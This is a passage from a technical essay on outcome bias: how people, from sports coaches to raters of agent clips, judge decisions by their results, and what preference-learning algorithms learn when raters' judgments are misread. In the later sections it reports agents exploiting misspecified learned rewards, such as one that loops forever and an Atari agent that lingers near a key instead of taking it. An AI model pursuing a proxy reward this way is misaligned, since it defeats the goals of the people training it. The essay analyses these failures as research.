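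These findings are consistent with each other if ratings depend on which differences a comparison makes visible. When raters see the same decision lead to different results, they can see the role of luck, and those who want to be consistent will rate both cases alike. When they see two different decisions and the worse one happened to pay off, the better decision has the worse result, and results are often easier to compare. The lottery example is a conflict of this kind. A rater who sees one buyer win and another lose may well notice that they made the same choice, while a rater who sees a winner next to a man who walked past gets no such reminder. This explanation is a conjecture, and testing it would require showing raters the same clips alone, paired with the same decision and a different result, and paired with a different decision. The results from Sezer and colleagues may also not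 carry over fully, even to people judging gambles, because fair and selfish intentions differ from good and bad bets.

### Coaches who change the team after a narrow loss

Students and online workers may be careless because nothing depends on their answers. Professional sport allows a test with experienced judges and real stakes, and its results often vary almost at random. A basketball team that wins by one point has hardly played better than one that loses by one point, so if coaches treat the two results very differently, they are reacting to something close to luck.

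Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that pattern in American football, where coaches changed strategy more often after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow. The published version (2015) is about professional basketball. Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that the data covered more than 20,000 games in the NBA, the top American league. Coaches were 17 per cent more likely to change their starting players after a close loss than after a close win. The probability of a change dropped abruptly between losing by one point and winning by one. Yet teams that narrowly lost and teams that narrowly won had almost the same share of wins in the five games before and in the five games after.

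Accounts differ on the size of the effect. BYU's *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, a news item from the economists' university, reports that coaches changed the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. That is a relative increase of about 33 per cent rather than 17, perhaps because the two figures rest on different definitions of a narrow game. The economists also estimated that these hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

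Free throws provide a second test. Nobody may obstruct the shooter, so the opposing coach has almost no control over whether the shot goes in. If the opponents scored on 80 per cent of their free throws instead of 70, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. Teams don't consistently differ in how well opponents shoot free throws against them, as they would if some coaches told players to foul only poor shooters. The betting market didn't predict this luck either. The effect on line-ups is small, but hard to explain as a reaction to the team's own play.

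Pressure on coaches is a more serious rival explanation. Team owners often dismiss coaches who lose, so a coach may change the line-up to be seen doing something, even without believing the old one was wrong. Owners and fans would then be the ones showing outcome bias. Under either explanation, someone with a lot at stake treats a one-point loss as a failure.

Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the basketball result and found the same bias in the top women's league, in college basketball and among National Football League coaches. They also report that the bias has weakened over time, so it is not a fixed feature of how experts judge. They don't establish why it weakened.

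### Footballers and the width of a goalpost

When a football hits the post, a few centimetres determine whether it goes in or bounces away. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, used such shots as a natural experiment. According to an account in The Conversation, 2,387 shots went in off the post or crossbar and 10,679 bounced away. The researchers matched each goal with misses taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot on the pitch.

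Journalists gave the scorers much higher match ratings, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. The two groups had performed equally well on average, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019). The effect was larger when the goal decided the match and when the player was not yet established.

The higher ratings may not be a mistake, because a goal changes the score of the match and a journalist may take a match rating to mean a player's contribution rather than skill. Playing time is better evidence of outcome bias, because a coach choosing next week's team should care about future performance, and the lucky scorers did not perform better afterwards. The larger effect for newer players has a partly rational explanation, since a coach who knows less about a player should learn more from each match. But the coach should learn nothing about either kind of player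 from a difference in outcome that is only luck.

Penalty shoot-outs make it possible to test for outcome bias in ratings of players who did not contribute to the deciding result. When a knockout match ends in a draw, a short series of penalty kicks decides the winner, and earlier research suggests that the result is unrelated to how the teams played in the match. In *Outcome Bias in Subjective Ratings of Performance*, Kausel, Rodríguez and Ventura (2019) examined reporters' ratings of 1,157 players in 43 such matches. Players on the winning side got higher ratings, even after the researchers excluded everyone who took part in the shoot-out.

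*When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) reports a similar pattern among coaches. After narrow losses, compared with narrow wins, coaches sharply lowered their ratings of professional players, and player turnover tripled. The bias was greater where coaches had to make up for incomplete objective measures of performance. Results also have the most legitimate value as evidence in those cases, so people may be taking a reasonable habit too far, as Baron and Hershey suggested.

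Club owners judge managers in the same way. *Outcome bias in managerial decisions* (van Ours, 2026) examines mid-season replacements of managers in Europe's five major leagues between 2017/18 and 2024/25, and finds that clubs tended to react to recent results rather than to indicators of how well the team was playing. This conclusion depends on those indicators measuring performance accurately. Another study of dismissals, *Outcome Bias under Pressure* (2024), tries to measure luck directly instead of relying on narrow results, but acknowledges that it surely misses some sources of luck.

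### Executives who gain from rising prices

The evidence from business is weaker. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, define luck as observable changes in a company's performance that its chief executive can't control, such as an oil company's gains when the price of oil rises. They found that chief executives' pay responds as much to a dollar of lucky gains as to a dollar of gains in general.

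Boards that mistake luck for skill could explain this result, but there are several other possible explanations. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that executives may have gained control of the process that sets their pay, in which case the pay would not reflect a misjudgment. Share-based pay also rises with the share price without anyone judging the executive's decisions. *Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation* (2003) adds that pay linked to the stock market exposes the executive to market risk, so the expected gain is only the normal return for bearing that risk.

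That paper also reported that executives gain more from good luck than they lose from bad luck, which many researchers took as a sign of self-dealing. *Symmetry in Pay for Luck* (Daniel, Li and Naveen, 2020) tested this in more than 200 ways and found no such asymmetry. According to Drexel University, the earlier results could be reproduced but did not hold over a longer period or outside the largest firms. Outcome bias explains pay that rises and falls equally with luck slightly better than self-dealing does, but ordinary share ownership explains it just as well.

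### From human decisions to agent behaviour

Experience, money and an explicit statement of the odds don't remove the influence of luck. A designer who hires expert raters or pays them well therefore has no reason to expect pure decision judgments, though pure outcome judgments are just as unlikely. In the roulette experiment, people who rated the same gamble with different results rated the winning version higher in 60 per cent of pairs and the losing version higher in 12 per cent. If the ties were split evenly, the winning version would be ahead in 74 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent under pure decision judgments and 100 per cent under pure outcome judgments.

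Baron and Hershey asked people to judge the quality of thinking, so those who let the result influence them were departing from the instructions. Raters answer a different question, and if it is simply which of two clips is better, outcomes may influence them more than they influenced people in these experiments.

Some of the psychology may not apply to software. People who defended judging by outcomes in 1988 said that good luck is a trait some physicians have, or that they couldn't respect a doctor responsible for a death. Brownback and Kuhn's players were punishing a person, and Sezer and colleagues asked about fairness and selfishness. A simulated robot gives a rater little reason for blame or gratitude, which should weaken the bias. In *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, Hong and Henrich (2026) also found experimental evidence of a more general mistake, crediting skill for what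 chance produced. But that mistake doesn't obviously need a human target.

Raters of clips also seldom know the odds, so the case for treating outcomes as evidence is much stronger for them than for Baron and Hershey's subjects. If a robot takes a shortcut and falls, the fall is a good reason to think that the shortcut was dangerous. But a rater who has watched the same shortcut a hundred times knows roughly how often it ends in a fall, and one more fall is little evidence of whether the robot should have tried it.

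## Whether people comparing agent behaviour judge decisions or outcomes

Two studies have directly tested how people compare clips of an agent, and both use the same simulated delivery van. Knox and colleagues built the first version. The van moves one cell at a time on a 10-by-10 grid. An ordinary move subtracts 1 point, and a move onto brick subtracts 2. A coin adds 1 point, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and ends the drive. Hitting a sheep subtracts 50 points and also ends the drive.

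Raters first learned these rules by driving the van on practice maps, with the points presented as dollars. Each rater compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives, most of them three moves long. They could choose either drive, call the two equal or say they couldn't tell. After exclusions, the dataset contains 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could check how well each preference model predicted these answers. They used the same cross-entropy loss as in training, averaged over the answers, where lower is better. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. At that loss, the regret model typically gave the rater's choice a probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for partial return. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual answers well.

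A second test covered only pairs with the same difference in partial return. Among these, raters still tended to prefer the drive that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. People therefore consider where the van ends up as well as the points it collects on the way.

These results can't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes. Nothing in the task is random, so regret and change in expected return make the same predictions, and the loss of 0.57 supports both equally.

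### The same van with tunnels

The tunnel experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues appears to be the only published test that compares the two models on human preferences in a task with random outcomes. It is easy to miss because the January 2025 version of their paper covered only partial return and regret. The April 2026 version adds the tunnels and the change in expected return.

When the van enters a tunnel, it comes out at another tunnel at random, at no extra cost. This is a good bet when the van is far from the destination, because it may come out much closer, but a bad bet when the van is already near. On the map raters saw, the two leftmost tunnels are worth entering and the two rightmost are not.

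An invented example shows how the models can give different results when a van enters a tunnel. A van near the destination can expect 47 more points if it stays on the road. A tunnel beside it leads to an exit worth 49 points or one worth 39, with equal chances, so entering is worth 44 on average. Entering therefore has a regret of 3, whichever exit the van reaches. If it reaches the better exit, its luck is +5 and its change in expected return is +2. A second van that starts in the same place and stays on the road has a regret of 0 and a change in expected return of 0.

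A rater who judges by change in expected return prefers the lucky van about 88 per cent of the time, while one who judges by regret prefers the van on the road about 95 per cent of the time. But if the tunnel leads to the worse exit, the first van's change in expected return is −8, and both raters prefer the van on the road. A comparison with a van that stays on the road therefore distinguishes the two models of the rater only if a bad bet turns out well or a good bet turns out badly.

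Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a similar pair of drives, but their caption contradicts itself. It lists the change-in-expected-return model as favouring the left drive, which has the better outcome, and then as favouring the right drive, which has the better decisions. Only the first statement fits their definitions. The second is probably a copying mistake, because the caption of a neighbouring picture, which shows a task without chance, correctly ends with the same words.

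The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups until each had ten usable participants. The procedure otherwise followed an earlier experiment on question wording, in which each person compared 50 pairs of drives and all groups judged the same 500 pairs. Only the question differed between groups:

- The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?"
- The question aimed at regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"
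- The question aimed at change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?" It should draw attention both to the points earned and to where the van ends up.

The table shows how often each model's preferred drive was also the rater's choice. The researchers report both figures only for the neutral question.

| Question | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 67.8% | 65.9% |
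| Better decision-making | not reported | 61.2% |
| Prefer to start with | 69.4% | not reported |

With the neutral question, the two models did almost equally well. The question about decision-making should have raised the figure for regret, but it was 4.7 percentage points lower. With the question about outcomes, the figure for the model it targeted was only 1.6 points higher. Neither difference is statistically significant.

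Measured by the loss instead, both questions moved answers towards the intended model, but these shifts were also far from significant (p = 0.41 for regret and 0.88 for change in expected return). In the only significant shift, which was unintended, answers to the outcome question fitted regret better than answers to the neutral question did.

The wording may be responsible. A person who has to pick a path "to start with" is choosing the beginning of a longer drive, and may consider which moves are sensible as if the results were not yet known. That would be closer to judging the decision than the outcome. This is a conjecture, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also expect that other wordings could work better.

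### How much thirty raters can show

The experiment was too small to detect modest effects of wording. The researchers chose 500 pairs using data from an earlier experiment, in which showing scores to raters changed the models' accuracy by 20 to 27 percentage points. With about 500 answers per group, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 8 or 9 points. That calculation treats the answers as independent, but they came from only ten people per group, so the true threshold is probably higher.

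Most of the 500 pairs probably can't distinguish the two models, because luck is zero and the models make the same prediction when neither van enters a tunnel. In the earlier wording experiment, most drives consisted of three random moves. If the tunnel experiment used the same kind of drives, and its map had four tunnels among 100 cells, a random move would enter a tunnel about 4 per cent of the time. At least one van would enter a tunnel in roughly a fifth of the pairs. Perhaps half of those, or about 50 pairs, would distinguish the models.

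The gap between the two accuracy figures comes only from pairs on which the models disagree. Let $m$ be the share of such pairs, and let $p$ be the share of them in which raters side with the outcome. Leaving ties aside, the gap for the neutral question is

$$0.678 - 0.659 = m\,(2p - 1)$$

The next table gives the solution for three possible values of $m$, assuming about 475 usable answers. These are original calculations. The last column gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, which again assumes that answers are independent.

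| Pairs on which the models disagree | Number of pairs | Answers siding with the outcome | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 69% | 50–88% |
| 10% | 48 | 60% | 46–73% |
| 20% | 95 | 55% | 45–65% |

These percentages depend partly on how consistent the raters were. On pairs where the models agree, people chose the drive that both models favoured only about 70 per cent of the time. If raters were equally inconsistent on the disputed pairs, those who cared only about outcomes would choose the drive with the better outcome about 70 per cent of the time, and those who cared only about decisions would choose it about 30 per cent of the time. The first two intervals include 70 per cent and none includes 30, which is weak evidence that raters did not judge decisions alone. The evidence is weaker still if the disputed pairs are mostly close calls, because both kinds of rater would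 then choose that drive closer to 50 per cent of the time.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't report how many pairs the models disagree on, or how raters answered them, but a reanalysis of their released preference data could supply both. It would need to treat pairs with equal regret separately, such as two vans that enter the same tunnel and come out in different places. A rater who cares most about decisions may still use the result to choose between equally good ones, and that shouldn't count as evidence of outcome bias.

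A new experiment could select pairs in which the better decision led to the worse outcome. If raters split 60 to 40 on such pairs, about 200 of them would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference from an even split. The experiment would need more pairs if answers from the same person are similar. Knox and colleagues selected pairs in a similar way in 2022, including many that partial return and regret ranked differently.

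The results are also hard to interpret because each of the two special questions has only one reported accuracy figure. The drop in regret's accuracy from 65.9 to 61.2 per cent could mean that the question about decision-making made people pay more attention to outcomes, which would be strange. It could equally mean that these ten people answered less carefully. In the first case, the accuracy of change in expected return should have stayed the same or risen, and in the second it should have fallen too.

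The unintended shift towards regret is doubtful for a similar reason, since the ten people who saw the outcome question may just have been more consistent. In their chance-free experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered whether an intervention had simply helped people understand the task. They argue that the group's answers would then have been the easiest to predict under every model, but they were not. In the tunnel experiment, however, answers to the outcome question had the lowest loss under both regret and change in expected return, and answers to the neutral question had the highest.

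The significance test may also exaggerate the unintended shift. It compares how well a model predicts two groups' answers to each pair, and ignores pairs with no difference. The published statistics imply that the tests of the intended shifts used about 140 pairs for regret and 120 for change in expected return, while the test of the unintended shift used more than 320. This is probably because the researchers fit the scale of the rewards separately for each group. If two groups get different scales, the model's predictions differ slightly even for pairs that both groups answered identically. Hundreds of tiny differences in the same direction can then produce a significant result, although few people changed their choice.

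### Who was left out

The rules for excluding raters could also have affected the answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discard all data from anyone who ever prefers a drive that ends at a sheep to one that doesn't. The last pair each person sees always offers that choice. The rule is sensible in a task without chance, because a van hits a sheep only if it drives into one.

With tunnels, the same rule could exclude the people who judge decisions most consistently. In the illustration described above, a sheep stands on one of the tunnel exits, so a van can make a good bet but come out at the sheep and lose 50 points. Someone who judges only decisions should prefer this van to one that makes a poor choice but gets lucky. The rule would treat that answer as a sign of inattention and exclude the person, whereas someone who judges only outcomes would never give it.

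Whether this happened depends on the map. In describing the map used in the actual experiment, the researchers mention only the risk of coming out farther from the destination. If no tunnel exit had a sheep on it, the rule probably did little harm. The researchers don't report how many people they excluded from the tunnel experiment.

The related studies excluded many participants. Knox and colleagues started with 143 people, then removed 58 based on a comprehension survey and another 35 because they had preferred hitting a sheep. In the chance-free experiment on wording, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 33 of 60 people. With this many people removed, the exclusion rule could affect which kind of judgment appears typical.

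Removing participants can also make randomly assigned groups less comparable. In an experiment that trained people to follow a particular model, researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the untrained group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, recruiting replacements until each group had ten people. The untrained group therefore contained only people who understood the task without extra help, while training may have helped weaker participants stay in the other group.

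### Displays, training and wording

Wording had no clear effect in the tunnel experiment, but the chance-free experiments show that designers can influence how people compare clips. The table gives the share of choices that the target model predicted, first for a neutral group and then for a group that the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Target | Neutral group | Influenced group |
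|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 39–43 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the score | 39–43 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
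| Wording of the question | 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In the display experiment, raters saw either each drive's partial return or its regret, which the screen called "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use the number, but many evidently did. This method has little practical use by itself, because calculating the number requires the reward function the designer is trying to learn. But the experiment does show that displaying a number can change how people judge.

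Training is more practical. The researchers taught people to calculate one of the two scores, showed them a worked example and had them practise on pairs of drives with feedback. They also told people how not to choose, for example telling those learning partial return to ignore whether the van looked likely to score more later. The effect isn't due to training alone, because the question changed too. People trained on partial return were then asked which path had the highest "score so far", which is almost an instruction to apply the rule.

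The partial return rule carried over to a new task with a spaceship and different rewards, but the regret rule did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret took too much mental effort. People trained on regret rated their ability to calculate it at 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.0 for partial return. They also found it harder to stay focused, though their average rating for difficulty was only 2.4, where 1 means very easy. There may also have been little room for improvement, since the neutral group already made the choice that regret predicted 73 per cent of the time, and no intervention raised this above 76.

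Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" made people follow partial return about 10 percentage points more often. Asking about "better decision-making" made no measurable difference. But in a task without chance, judging decisions isn't separate from judging outcomes, so that question couldn't steer people from one to the other. At most, it could have made them less interested in points alone, or more careful.

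In all four neutral groups, regret predicted more choices than partial return did. This supports the 2022 finding that people consider a drive's prospects without being told to. Partial return is therefore a poor description of how people judge these clips, even before considering luck. But like the 2022 study, the four experiments can't show which of the two richer models describes people better.

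People also approved more of the regret rule, which includes future prospects. After training, they rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for the regret rule and 4.2 for partial return. In the experiment with the spaceship, the averages were 6.6 and 4.8.

The rule that people learned was not really about decisions, so these ratings are weaker evidence that people judge decisions than they may appear. The researchers taught people to prefer the drive with the "biggest possible final score", which is the points so far plus the most that the van can still earn. This is the change in expected return without the value of the starting position, which is the same for both drives. They taught this version because it is simpler and gives the same answer as regret when nothing is random.

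The same rule would favour the lucky van when there are tunnels. In the invented example above, the van that enters the tunnel and comes out at the better exit has a possible final score of 49, compared with 47 for the van that stays on the road. A rater who agrees with the rule would choose the van that made the worse decision. The ratings of 6.3 and 6.6 therefore show that people want a judgment to include future prospects, but not whether they want it to exclude luck.

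A designer who wants raters to judge decisions in a task with random outcomes would need to train them to average over all the exits a tunnel could lead to, including those the van did not reach. None of these experiments taught that skill. It is harder than adding up points, and the trouble with transferring regret to a new task suggests that teaching it may take more than one short session.

### Praise and punishment during training

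People can also teach an agent through evaluative feedback, which means rating each step as it happens instead of comparing two clips. Research on this method shows that people judge an action partly by what they expected of the agent. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without stepping on green ones. After each step, the workers moved a slider between −50 and 50, labelled from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

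The workers read that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, but a program controlled everything the dog did. For two rounds, the dog behaved as described. A bad dog walked through the green cells, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

In that round, everyone therefore saw the same first step with the same result, but their feedback depended on how the dog had behaved earlier. On average, they praised the step when it was an improvement, giving +9.8 to dogs that had been bad, and punished it otherwise, giving −18.3 to dogs that had been alright and −10.8 to dogs that had been good.

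MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the advantage, which is the expected return of an action minus the expected return of the learner's usual behaviour. Like regret, the advantage does not depend on luck, but it compares the action with what this learner normally does instead of the best possible action, so an action can receive praise without being optimal.

The experiment supports the idea that people compare an action with past behaviour, but it doesn't test whether they ignore luck, because the dog's steps had no random results. The ratings also didn't fully match the advantage. A dog that always takes the detour is behaving as usual when it takes it again, so its advantage is zero and it should get neutral feedback. These dogs got the lowest average rating, although their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the good dogs. The workers may have been punishing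 a persistent failure to improve.

Because luck averages to zero, a trainer who reacts to results could give the same average feedback for an action as one who reacts to decisions. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare individual reactions to lucky and unlucky instances of the same action.

People might also judge differently when they know they are teaching. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to studies in which people sometimes overrode their own judgments because they believed their answers would shape a learning system. A teacher has reason to praise a sensible action that ended badly, since the learner should repeat it. Telling raters that an agent will learn from their answers could therefore encourage them to judge the decision rather than the outcome, but nobody seems to have tested this with random outcomes.

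### What raters expect the agent to do next

Raters' beliefs about an agent also affect how they compare clips. In a study with human raters, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that simple prompts that changed people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a car can take a short route along the edge of a cliff or a longer route away from the edge. The short route is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who expects mistakes may reasonably prefer the long one.

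Dandekar and colleagues adapt the regret model. The standard version assumes the agent will act optimally after each action. Theirs uses the policy the rater expects the agent to follow, and scores each action by its advantage under that policy. The rater still judges an action by its expected results, but those expectations depend on how the rater expects the agent to behave.

This creates a kind of chance even when nothing in the task is random. In another of their examples, a risky action always leads to the same state, where the agent must choose between winning and losing. The risky action is worth taking only if the agent will choose correctly at least half the time. The rater can't control that choice or predict it with certainty, so the agent's possible mistake resembles a coin flip. A rater who sees the agent choose correctly could credit its skill or dismiss the success as luck.

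The same uncertainty affects how we interpret the tunnel experiment. Both regret and change in expected return assume perfect driving after the clip ends. If the clips consisted mostly of random moves, as in the earlier wording experiment, raters would have seen the van drive badly. Raters who expected it to keep driving badly would value an exit 10 steps from the destination less than either model assumes, because it might never arrive. Both models would then make wrong predictions for reasons unrelated to luck.

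A model could allow for this by using the rater's own estimate of the van's prospects, as Marklund and Van Roy do in their "bootstrapped return". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave that approach to future work. To apply it to the tunnels, researchers would need to ask raters how well they expected the van to drive and where they thought each tunnel might lead.

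## What is learned when decision judgments are read as outcome judgments, or the reverse

The designer of a learning algorithm must choose one preference model, although raters may judge by another or switch between several. The coin-flip problem shows what happens when the model doesn't match how raters judge. The safe action gives 0, and the gamble gives either a prize or −10 with equal chances, so gambling is right only if the prize is above 10. The coin-flip calculations below are original unless a paper is cited, and they assume unlimited labels with the usual logistic noise except where stated.

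### Decision judgments read as summed reward

If the prize is 11, gambling is worth 0.5 on average. A rater who judges decisions gives the winning and the losing clip the same score, and prefers either of them to the safe clip 62 per cent of the time. An algorithm that assumes summed reward can only reproduce these answers by giving winning and losing the same reward, 0.5 above the reward for playing safe. The result is a function called the optimal advantage, plus an arbitrary constant:

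$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

This is the negative of one step's regret. It equals 0 for an optimal action and is negative for any other, so here it is 0 for gambling and −0.5 for playing safe. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards gambles, which is correct. If the prize is 9, gambling gets −0.5 and playing safe gets 0, so the agent correctly plays safe.

Knox and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper that using the optimal advantage as a reward leads to optimal behavior in every task, provided that the algorithm learns the advantage exactly. By definition, the highest optimal advantage in every state is 0, and the actions that reach it are the optimal actions of the original task. When the advantage is used as the reward, no policy can collect more than 0 in total, and a policy that always picks a zero-reward action collects exactly 0. Every state is therefore worth 0, so the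 agent can ignore future rewards and take the action with the highest immediate reward, which is optimal in the original task.

Marklund and Van Roy prove a similar result for the advantage over any fixed policy, optimal or not. Using that advantage as the reward changes every policy's value from a given starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Mistaking learned advantages for rewards can speed up training, because the agent no longer has to look ahead. In 100 small grid worlds, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from advantages fitted to 100,000 noiseless regret labels than from the true rewards. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why methods based on summed reward work so well despite describing people's judgments poorly. They still consider the reinforcement learning step wasteful, since an agent could just take the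 action with the highest learned advantage.

### Errors that stop the agent from finishing

The proof requires the best action in every state to score exactly 0, and comparisons don't guarantee that. Suppose the agent in the coin-flip problem can also wait, which costs 1 point and returns it to the start. With a prize of 11, the advantages are 0 for gambling, −0.5 for playing safe and −1 for waiting. Comparisons of one-step clips depend only on the differences between these numbers, so 2, 1.5 and 1 fit the labels equally well. An agent that treats the second set as rewards can wait forever and collect a point each time. An agent that picks the action with the highest number still gambles.

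Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned function in 1,080 runs on small grids. Performance differed in only 75. In 73 of those, the most rewarding loop, a route that ends where it began, predicted which approach did better. The agent never finishes if that loop's total reward is positive, even in a task it should complete, and always finishes if the total is negative, even in a task it should continue.

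One remedy is to let clips continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This gives the comparisons a fixed reference point, and in the experiments it moved the highest learned value in each state closer to 0. Manually shifting those values to 0 removed the difference between the two approaches. Knox and colleagues advise against this shift because it could change the optimal policy if raters had actually judged by summed reward.

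Human labels have caused larger failures. In the 2022 delivery-van study, Knox and colleagues first fitted rewards to 1,437 human preferences. The partial return model always produced policies worse than random moves, while the regret model always produced near-optimal ones. They then collected 375 more preferences solely to help the partial return model. With the combined data, both models always produced near-optimal policies when trained on about 180 or more labels, but the regret model succeeded more often with fewer. Nothing in the van's world was random, so these failures came from ignoring the van's prospects rather than from luck.

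### When the odds change

Treating the advantage as a reward has a cost that stays hidden as long as the coin is fair. Suppose the chance of winning falls from 50 to 10 per cent. With a prize of 11, the gamble is now worth

$$0.1 \times 11 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -7.9$$

The learned reward still gives 0 for gambling, whether the agent wins or loses, and −0.5 for playing safe, so the agent keeps gambling and loses 7.9 points on average. More training with the new coin doesn't help, because the learned reward doesn't penalise losing. The opposite error is also possible. If the prize is 9 and the chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, the agent keeps playing safe even though the gamble is worth 7.1.

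Outcome labels read as summed reward don't have this problem, provided that the learner has found the right sizes of the rewards.

Reading decision labels as regret doesn't solve the problem either, because labels from a fair coin determine only the average of the win and the loss, as with the reversed payoffs earlier. If training also penalises large rewards, it favours a reward of 0.5 for both results, and the agent again gambles with the bad coin.

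Decision labels from a second coin would fill the gap. If raters also judge gambles with a 10 per cent chance of winning, the learner has two equations. Write $w$ for the reward for winning and $l$ for the reward for losing, with the safe reward at 0:

$$0.5\,w + 0.5\,l = 0.5, \qquad 0.1\,w + 0.9\,l = -7.9$$

The only solution is $w = 11$ and $l = -10$. The second equation would be hard to measure in practice, because only about one label in 2,700 would favour the bad gamble.

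### Outcome judgments read as regret

Reading outcome judgments as decision judgments does more damage in the coin-flip problem. The regret model scores a clip by the action and not its result, so the gamble gets the same score whether it wins or loses. A rater who judges by outcome and never errs prefers the gamble to the safe action whenever it wins, which is half the time. The best fit therefore gives both actions the same score, whether the prize is 1 or 1,000. A learner that infers rewards from this tie will set the prize at 10, the only value at which the two actions are equally good.

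With a finite dataset, the learned policy depends on chance. If the data contain 100 comparisons of a gamble with the safe action, there is a 46 per cent chance that more than half show a win and the agent gambles, and an equal chance that fewer than half do and it plays safe.

Logistic noise barely helps. The log-odds formula gives the gamble a learned lead of about 0.00006 with a prize of 11 and −0.0002 with a prize of 9. The signs are correct, but the differences are too small to detect with any realistic dataset.

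Reading outcome judgments as decision judgments can also do harm when nothing is random. In an example by Marklund and Van Roy, an agent in a good state can stay there for a tiny penalty or move to a bad state for no penalty. Every action in the bad state has a penalty of 1. A rater who compares one-step clips by summed reward prefers moving. If the learner interprets that preference as a comparison of regret, moving appears to be the better decision, so the agent leaves the good state.

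### Prospects mistaken for reward

Outcome judgments often include what is likely to happen next, and a model of summed reward has no separate term for that. If raters judge by the change in expected return, a reward function can absorb the state values as bonuses that cancel along a run, provided it depends on the states before and after each step and not on a single state. These bonuses leave the optimal policy unchanged, even if the odds of chance events change.

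In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse that second case. They assume that raters compare single steps from the same starting state and care about where each step leads. If the comparisons link all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. The agent then seeks out promising states for their own sake and may never use them.

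Their example has three states. An agent waits in an ordinary state with a reward of 0 until it gets a chance to enter a preparatory state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can move to a goal that gives a large reward, and then it returns to the ordinary state. If the wait averages 100 steps and the goal gives 20 points, the best policy earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. An agent that treats value as reward stays in the preparatory state and loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result.

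Even partial confusion between the two kinds of judgment can make staying in the preparatory state look better than moving on. If the learned reward for that state is 1 instead of −1, and the other two rewards are correct, staying appears to earn 1 point per step, compared with only about 0.21 for moving on.

The advantage would have caused no problem here. It subtracts the value of the state the agent is in, so staying in the preparatory state has an advantage of about −1.19 per step and moving on has an advantage of 0. Whether the misreading is harmless therefore depends on whether the learned reward keeps that subtraction.

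Marklund and colleagues cite an Atari agent from a 2018 experiment as a real example. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely because its learned reward function rewarded it for being close to success. They acknowledge that their formal definition is probably too strict for realistic tasks, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

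### Learning rewards from regret

If raters do judge decisions, the algorithm can assume from the start that their comparisons reflect regret. But regret is hard to compute exactly because it depends on the optimal values, which change whenever training adjusts the reward function. An exact method would have to solve the whole task again after each adjustment.

In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues use successor features to avoid this. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as reaching the destination or hitting a roadblock. For each policy in a fixed collection, they calculate once how much of each feature the policy will accumulate on average from every state and action. The policy's value under any candidate reward is then a weighted sum of these amounts. They estimate the optimal value as the highest value in the collection, using a smoothed maximum so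 that training can use its gradient.

In the coin-flip problem, the features are a win, a loss and a safe result. The gambling policy averages 0.5 wins and 0.5 losses, and the safe policy always gives one safe result. These two policies cover every possibility, so the estimate is exact except for the smoothing. If the chance of winning drops to 0.1, the designer can keep the learned weights and change only the averages, to 0.1 wins and 0.9 losses. This is the main reason to learn a reward rather than an advantage, but it works only if the weights are right.

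Choosing the policies is harder in complex tasks. Knox and colleagues also report that their method is slower than fitting partial return and that its training loss was unstable, even though the delivery task needed only six features.

### Learning a policy without a reward

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, skip the reward function altogether. They use a version of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, with a number $\alpha$ that sets the size of the bonus. In this version, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the optimal advantage determine each other:

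$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

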